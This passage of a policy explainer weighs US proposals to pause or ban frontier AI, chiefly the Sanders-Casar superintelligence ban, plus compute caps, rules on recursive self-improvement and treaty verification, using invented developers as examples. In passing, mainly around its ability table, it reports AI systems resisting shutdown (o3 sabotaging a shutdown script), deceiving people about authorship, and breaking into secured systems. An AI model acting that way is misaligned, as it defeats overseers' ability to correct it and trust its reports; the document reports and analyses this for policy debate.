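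States are likely to pass more laws in the meantime. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked for a veto. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's coming session, when he will sit in the chamber that stopped it.

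## Should the law slow or ban some AI development?

Most state and federal rules on frontier AI in the United States let developers keep building more capable models if they meet certain requirements. Some lawmakers want to stop part of that work.

### Ways to stop

A pause can end on a fixed date. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked AI labs to pause for at least six months and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The leading labs did not pause.

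A limit on training compute stops only the largest runs and needs no end date. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, Alder, the largest of the invented developers, could not repeat its run of 4 × 10^26, but Cedar, at 8 × 10^25, could continue as before.

Lawmakers can also tie the end of a halt to a condition. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. A ban on a defined kind of system lasts until Congress repeals it.

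A fixed date is hard to manipulate, but it may arrive before anyone has made the technology safer. A condition avoids that problem but gives a lot of power to whoever is responsible for meeting it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the progressive caucus in the House, proposed a bill that combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. They announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. Both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the midterms, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

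According to the sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders and Casar's bill would ban any person or entity from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed. A company that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action forcing it to dissolve. A person who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years.

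The pause would affect far more companies. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would start at once and stop work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same level. All four invented developers would have to stop, including Cedar, which has no duties under the American frontier laws, and Dogwood, which used 2 × 10^25 operations to modify someone else's model.

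Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Many specialised scientific models could continue. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, used less than a thousandth of the threshold. But hospitals would have to wait longer for better general-purpose models.

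The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then face what amounts to a full licensing system. They would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

Making staffing a condition for ending the pause would let a hostile president defeat the law's purpose, either by hiring quickly and approving very weak rules or by leaving posts empty so that the pause became indefinite. The Senate could also cause delay by refusing to confirm a secretary. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. The bill would work better if it set minimum standards for the rules and ended the pause on a fixed date unless Congress extended it.

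### Would it ban models that already exist?

A system would count as superintelligence if it exceeded human cognitive performance across most domains or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, raised the bill's threshold for AI performance relative to people before they introduced it. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. In the later press release, a system must exceed human performance across most domains to count.

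Neither summary specifies which people an AI would have to outperform. A prosecutor could argue that GPT-6 Astra already beats a typical adult in most kinds of mental work, since few adults can write professional software, explain a contract and solve university mathematics problems. It would be much harder to argue that any current model beats the best specialists in most fields, given the weaknesses Anthropic found in Mythos 5. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so the choice of comparison group matters a lot in a law that carries 20 years in prison.

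Nobody has shown that a current model could overthrow a government. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from able to do so. But officials can't safely test for this ability directly, so they would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

Accounts of the bill differ on how it treats those lesser abilities. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. Crowell & Moring treats a similar list as part of the definition of superintelligence, including the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

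Current models have shown several of these abilities. In 2025, for example, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script during tests.

| Ability | Evidence from current or recent models | Would an existing model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering secured systems without permission | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models did so during tests | Yes |
| Deceiving people | Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a person's work | Probably |
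| Speeding up AI research | The sponsors state that models can already automate research to build smarter AI | Yes, on the sponsors' own account |
| Resisting shutdown | o3 sometimes did so in tests | Possibly |
| Helping design biological weapons | Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but judged Mythos 5 to be below its upper threshold | Depends how much help counts |
| Exceeding people in most domains | Strong results in many fields, with clear weaknesses | Depends which people |
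| Disempowering humanity | None | No |

If the precursor list is a ban, it probably makes today's leading models illegal. If it is a list of things to monitor, existing models are probably safe from the permanent ban but could still need a charter. Congress would have to specify in the text which it is. It would also have to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability when a classifier blocks customers from using it. An open-weight model should count as having the ability, because anyone can run it without the classifier.

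### Rules for AI that builds AI

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Two other proposals deal with recursive self-improvement more directly.

Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, says the act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails were in place. It would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards.

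Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Rep. Lori Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would instead require disclosure and audits. Developers could continue the work, but outsiders would learn more about it.

Suppose AI wrote 60% of the code for Alder's next model and chose 30% of the experiments, while people approved every training run. Under a disclosure rule, Alder could report those figures, and an auditor could check whether people reviewed the work before approving each run. Under Khanna's proposal, someone would have to decide whether the model was "capable of" recursive self-improvement. That would be hard to decide because developers already use models to write code and usually hand over more of the work gradually.

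Disclosure therefore seems the better first step, but it has to be frequent. If AI doubled the speed of research, an auditor who visited every six months would find a year's worth of progress at the old pace each time. Disclosure also can't stop Alder if the figures are alarming. Congress could add a narrower ban, such as forbidding a model to change its successor's training or safeguards without a person's approval. Investigators could check compliance with such a rule more easily than they could determine what a model is capable of.

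Khanna's penalties for employees would make an engineer hesitate to switch off a monitoring system to meet a deadline. They could also make the engineer hide an honest mistake, so the law should punish only people who acted knowingly.

### Slowing down or stopping

Some people who build these systems support a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

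An employees' letter of July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used nearly the same phrase in September. Pacing is a different aim from a ban. A government could slow development by requiring more time for testing between larger models, without defining superintelligence or deciding that nobody may ever build it. Sanders thinks pacing is too weak. When you are heading for a cliff, he argued, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes."

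His comparison is convincing if the first serious failure would be irreversible. If failures get worse gradually, slower development gives people time to respond, with much smaller downsides. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, praised Sanders and Casar but called for a "more measured approach".

### The race with China

President Trump's objection is simple. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was well ahead of China.

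Suppose American developers lead by nine months and Congress imposes a two-year pause that China ignores. If Chinese developers kept up their current pace, the United States would end up 15 months behind. The real gap might be smaller, because Chinese developers train on the output of American models and copy published methods, so they would keep advancing during a pause but have less to copy.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, an excerpt from a television interview, he argues for seeking such agreements, as the United States did during the Cold War. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on these agreements. Sanders's office notes that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said in early 2026 that they would support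 slowing down if other countries did too. Their statements support a treaty more than a unilateral American pause.

A stronger reply to Trump is that winning a race to build something nobody can control is worthless, and China would have the same reason not to finish first. But this argument supports only the ban on superintelligence, not the pause at 10^25 operations, which would also stop work on models that people can control and that would help defend hospitals and power grids against Chinese hackers. Congress could sensibly vote on the ban and the pause separately.

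### What a pause buys

Andreessen's argument about lives lost to slow progress applies fully to a long pause. People would keep most of the benefits they get from existing models, but they would wait longer for better models.

A pause can also delay a danger without reducing it. Suppose a year's delay costs the public $500 billion in lost benefits, and a disaster would cost $100 trillion, the earlier figure for 10 million deaths. The pause is worth it only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. That could easily happen if researchers used the year to find better ways to control agents, but not if developers moved their engineers to other products and nobody paid for the safety research. A pause should therefore come with money for that research and permission to use powerful models for it.

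Computing power would keep growing during a pause in AI development. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers could start training runs four times as large on the day a two-year pause ended, and better algorithms would let them get more capability from the same amount of computation. This sudden jump might be more dangerous than gradual progress. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by raising a compute cap in steps after the pause, with tests at each step.

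Sanders's data-centre moratorium would slow the growth in computing power, though it would also affect computing unrelated to frontier models. It may be more popular than a ban on superintelligence. Voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November, Landes reports, but mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes are weak evidence that the public wants to stop AI research.

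### Who would control what remains

Halting frontier AI development would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors, who would have to wait for a department to open. Defenders of a ban can answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, because whoever controlled it could overwhelm every competitor.

That answer works only if the ban covers governments too. The sponsors' summary refers to any "person or entity", but courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government, so a ban meant to bind the Pentagon should name it. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill of 2025, as reproduced on congress.wiki, already calls for plans that include "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems likely to arise. A state monopoly would end the race between American companies but give one president enormous power.

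### Checking an international limit

A treaty would need a limit that inspectors can measure, and computing power is the obvious choice. But a low limit is hard to enforce. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. About 3,000 of them could reach 10^25 operations in a little over three months, using 4 or 5 megawatts of electricity, which is less than many ordinary data centres use. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would take about 300,000 chips and hundreds of megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellite imaging or power companies.

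Each country would first have to declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then need to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the run to check whether the result matched the saved copy.

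Inspectors could detect a banned run by checking a random sample of a data centre's chips. If a developer secretly used 5% of the chips for the run, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Random checks don't cover sites that a country never declared. To find those, inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory, with help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, which makes tracing easier, but recent experience is discouraging. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, helped provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department spent months investigating and handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, but did not restrict exports to the company until November 2026. That month, it also addressed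 a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Because of such rentals, knowing where a chip is may not reveal who is using it.

Arms control has dealt with some similar problems. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 on-site inspections each per year. But unlike a missile, an AI model can be copied onto a hard drive, and a data centre can switch from legal work to a banned training run without any visible change.

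Counting chips would also not be enough to verify a ban on superintelligence, because better algorithms might let developers build it with less compute. Inspectors would need to test each country's strongest models, but neither government would want to show the other its best hacking tools. Both might accept tests on secure computers that revealed only whether a model had passed, if engineers from both sides could inspect the equipment.

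### What the US-China talks have produced

In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not set up inspections.

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Xi visited Washington the same week. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged the two leaders to agree on basic inspections and safety standards. Sanders wanted them to ban superintelligence.

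The two governments agreed to much less. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could be valuable if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was a deliberate attack. But the channel doesn't limit what AI systems either country may train, and it doesn't give inspectors access to data centres.
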